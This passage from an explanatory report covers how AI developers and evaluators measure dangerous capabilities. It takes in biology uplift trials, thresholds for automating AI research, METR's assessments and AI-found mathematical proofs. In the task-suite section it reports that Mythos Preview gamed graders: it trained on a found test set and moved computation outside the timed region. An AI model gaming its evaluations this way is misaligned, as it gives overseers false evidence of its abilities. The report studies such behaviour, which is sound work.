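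Ho and Berg distinguish the tacit knowledge that a written test can partly cover from the kind people learn only by doing. Like Brent and McKelvey, they think sceptics may overstate this barrier, because virologists don't seem to rate physical skill far above the other obstacles. Attackers would also need a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed, but quite a few people already have access to one.

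The way to find out is to run trials with people in a laboratory, as Righetti proposed in 2024. SecureBio ranks evidence in four tiers, from least to most conclusive: arguments from general principles, tests on a computer, uplift trials in a laboratory, and an actual attack or near miss. Even after an attack or near miss, investigators might struggle to prove that AI had made the difference.

Cost explains why most of the evidence comes from computer tests. SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a large enough laboratory trial costs millions. It considers only one trial so far to be large enough, which was run by the research group Active Site. SecureBio makes benchmarks and has worked with Active Site, so it isn't a neutral judge of either, but few people would dispute the order of the tiers.

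Even a large trial can give misleading results. Ho and Berg point out that it may overestimate how much a model helps if the task is too easy, or if the organisers supply a laboratory that an attacker would have to build. It may also underestimate the help, because a volunteer with a few weeks is less persistent than someone who wants a weapon. New models appear so often that the results may also describe a model people have stopped using.

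SecureBio suggests using each trial to improve the cheaper tests. Researchers would record where volunteers failed and what the model had told them, then check whether the model shows the same weakness on benchmark questions about those steps. If it does, testers could run those questions on every new model and have some reason to believe the scores predict success in a laboratory. This works only if future users fail at the same steps as the volunteers. A better model might get users past those steps, and they might then fail at a later one that no benchmark covers.

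## AI research and mathematics: tasks without known answers

Developers also test whether a model could automate AI research. The worry is indirect harm from a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Anthropic fears that such fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. It has the same worry about automated research in energy, robotics and weapons.

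A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defined in September as within a factor of five. It also reaches the threshold if it can speed up AI progress dramatically, for example by fitting two years' progress into one. Speed that comes from hiring more people or buying more computers doesn't count. OpenAI tracks a similar ability, which it calls AI Self-Improvement. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI treated all three models as High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but none as High in self-improvement.

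### A task suite that stopped ruling anything out

Anthropic used to rely on a suite of research tasks. It set score thresholds for each task and equated each threshold with a number of hours of skilled human work. A model that failed probably lacked skills it would need to speed up research, so the suite could rule out danger. The table shows some results from April 2026, with the highest threshold for each task.

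| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Highest mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a low-level program faster | 190 times | 399 times | 300 times (40 hours) |
| Forecasting a series of numbers (error, lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | below 5.3 (40 hours) |
| Making language-model training faster | 34 times | 52 times | above 4 times (4–8 hours) |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot (score) | 20.96 | 30.87 | above 12 (4 hours) |
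| Writing a compiler for a new programming language | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% (40 hours) |

Mythos Preview missed only the compiler mark. Anthropic concluded that the suite no longer provided evidence that the model fell short of the threshold, and did not use these results in its decision. The scores also depend on the tools the model uses. With an experimental set of tools, Opus 4.6 made the low-level program 427 times faster, a larger speedup than Mythos Preview achieved with the standard tools.

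Mythos Preview also cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen before on these tasks. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's test set and trained its forecasting program on it, which can produce a high score even if the program forecasts poorly. In the language-model task, it moved the computation outside the part the grader timed, so that the timed part only had to look up the result. Anthropic excluded the attempts it flagged, and people checked the best scores by hand.

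A test by an outside partner is better evidence of reasoning because the models can't have read the solution, although they may have read about similar ideas. The partner gave them a machine-learning problem with an unpublished solution that depends on five key insights. Mythos Preview rediscovered four and Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The partner estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to come up with Mythos Preview's four insights, implement them and test them. Mythos Preview missed the fifth partly because it ran out of time and partly because it judged its own ideas poorly and drew conclusions too confidently. The partner cautioned that the problem was unusually easy to automate, since it was well defined and the model could quickly check whether an idea worked.

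### Relying on staff experience

Because the suite was saturated, Anthropic based its verdict mainly on everyday use of Mythos Preview. Its staff had used the model extensively, and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgement after talking to employees and watching how research was going. Anthropic conceded that, for this judgement, it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible".

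Anthropic also surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't do so this time. Those discussions might also have changed the minds of people who answered no, so Anthropic's suspicion is a weak reason to discount the yes answers.

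Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because research also needs computing power and extra effort brings diminishing returns. To double the pace of progress, the productivity gain would have to be roughly ten times larger. Suppose progress grows as a fixed power of productivity:

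$$\text{speed-up of progress} = u^{\alpha}$$

Here $u$ is the productivity gain. If doubling progress takes a gain of 40, $\alpha$ is about 0.19, and a gain of 4 speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.3. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, the same gain of 4 would double progress. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on $\alpha$, which is hard to measure.

Anthropic illustrated the staff's impression by publishing some of the model's failures. In one, a user asked whether Anthropic's programming interface accepts two user messages in a row. The model said yes, then said no, citing an outdated passage of documentation that it recalled. The user asked it to run a test, which showed that the first answer was right. In another, the model ran about 160 more experiments after it had finished optimising a program, most with identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best. A competent researcher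 would recognise both as mistakes. But Anthropic picked these examples to illustrate its conclusion, so they can't show how often such failures happen.

Anthropic also followed up on early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than people first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

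### Later verdicts

In September, Anthropic didn't run the old suite on Mythos 5.1. It relied again on everyday use, along with its capability index, internal measures of research speed, the CoBench test and an assessment by METR. It reported familiar weaknesses, such as stating easily checked guesses as facts, but this time quoted no examples.

METR tested Mythos 5.1 on three kinds of task. The model did very well at training a small language model quickly on a limited budget, though METR thought its training might have targeted similar tasks. It was still below expert level on the two kinds that required the most judgement, open-ended research and judging conceptual arguments. In November, METR (2026) considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

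The more heated dispute is about the pace of progress. METR's evaluators saw a great deal of internal data for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises their finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with AI tentatively accounting for 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. On a simple reading, 80% of a doubling is a speed-up of 1.8, just under Anthropic's example of dramatic acceleration.

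Anthropic's August report came in two versions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", but said in the private version that it might plausibly have passed that factor. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models in use that July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge who is right.

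Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Mowshowitz also objects to the company's November decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. Judging whether the threshold has been crossed doesn't require knowing whether the models reason or recall, because a model that only applied known engineering methods, but very fast, could still double the pace of progress.

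### A contest held after the training cutoff

Mathematics gives much clearer public evidence of novelty, because anyone with enough mathematical training can examine both the problem and the proof. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place after Mythos Preview's training cutoff. Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on it, and Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%.

The timing rules out memorised solutions to those problems. But the people who set them already had solutions, and they chose problems that very good school students can solve in a few hours with known techniques. A problem that professional mathematicians have failed to solve for decades is a much harder test. The three AI models that graded the proofs might also share a weakness, such as accepting a persuasive proof with a gap in it.

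### Problems that nobody had solved

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that for any $\varepsilon$ above zero, the number stays below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large enough. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026), nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

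The Jacobian conjecture is about maps made of polynomials, such as the one that sends $(x, y)$ to $(x, y + x^2)$. Another polynomial map undoes this one by subtracting $x^2$ from the second coordinate. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks small regions around each point. According to the conjecture, every polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere can be undone by another polynomial map.

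By July, work with Anthropic's model Fable had produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. It also settles every higher dimension, because the same map with the extra coordinates left unchanged is a counterexample there. To check it, a mathematician calculates the Jacobian determinant and confirms that two different points map to the same place, which means the map has no inverse. Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. The model therefore probably did not find it by trying formulas until one worked.

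The most famous of these problems is the Riemann hypothesis, from 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for suitable values of $s$ is

$$\zeta(s) = \frac{1}{1^s} + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \cdots$$

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function to nearly all complex numbers $s$. The Riemann hypothesis is that, apart from a well-understood set, every $s$ where the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

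On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude. Alpöge said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months. The Lean community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed it and a later 76,000-line version by computer.

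These results show that language models do more than repeat their training data. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, so neither the training data nor the web could contain a proof. The same is true of the other two results, so all three count as novel reasoning under the field's usual definition.

A proof can be new even if every technique in it is old, so a new proof doesn't show how far the model went beyond its sources. Lean can verify that each step follows from the ones before, but it can't identify which ideas are original. Because Alpöge guided Claude, the Riemann proof also can't show what Claude would have achieved without a mathematician.

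*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic's latest model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing. The model also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. That is impressive, but mathematicians have had a proof since the 1990s, so the model didn't need to discover one.

### Slow feedback in hazardous fields

Success on these tasks does not show that the same models can invent new weapons. A model working in Lean can test an idea within minutes or hours and try again thousands of times, whereas a biologist may wait weeks for one result, which may be ambiguous.

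Models are also easier to train on tasks whose answers can be checked quickly. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, attributes much of the progress in mathematics and programming to reinforcement learning, which works well when a program can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is vaguely defined or takes a long time to confirm.

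By this reasoning, mathematical ability should carry over best to fields where a computer can check the results. Computer security is one, because running an attack shows whether it works, and the new cryptographic weaknesses suggest that some ability has already carried over. Parts of AI research also qualify, such as making a program faster. Biology qualifies only where a simulation can replace an experiment, and even then a model may learn to exploit the simulation's errors.

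This argument concerns how likely the transfer is and doesn't set a limit. The specialists who tested Anthropic's models in biology rarely saw ideas they considered new, which fits the argument. But before 2026, many people would also have said that a language model could not settle the Riemann hypothesis. The general claim that models can't produce anything new is false, so a developer who wants to rule out new biological ideas now needs evidence from biology.

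### Choosing which problem to solve

Mathematicians had stated all three problems decades before language models existed, so the models did not have to decide what was worth proving. Research usually requires such decisions, and METR has begun to test whether models can make them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

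This weakness offers limited protection against misuse. An attacker already has a goal and can give it to the model, just as mathematicians gave models the Riemann hypothesis. The attacker would still have to choose between approaches, drop the ones that aren't working and decide which experiments are worth the money. An experienced team could make those choices itself and leave the rest to the model, but a novice probably couldn't.

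According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company said it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

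Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on November 29. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two statements may be compatible, because AI could have become essential to Google DeepMind's work without making progress much faster. Anthropic described a similar situation in September, when it said its models were a key factor in keeping up its current rate of progress but saw no clear signs of a dramatic acceleration beyond that rate. Alternatively, the situation at Google DeepMind may have changed within a few weeks, since it released four models in the seven weeks to mid-November.
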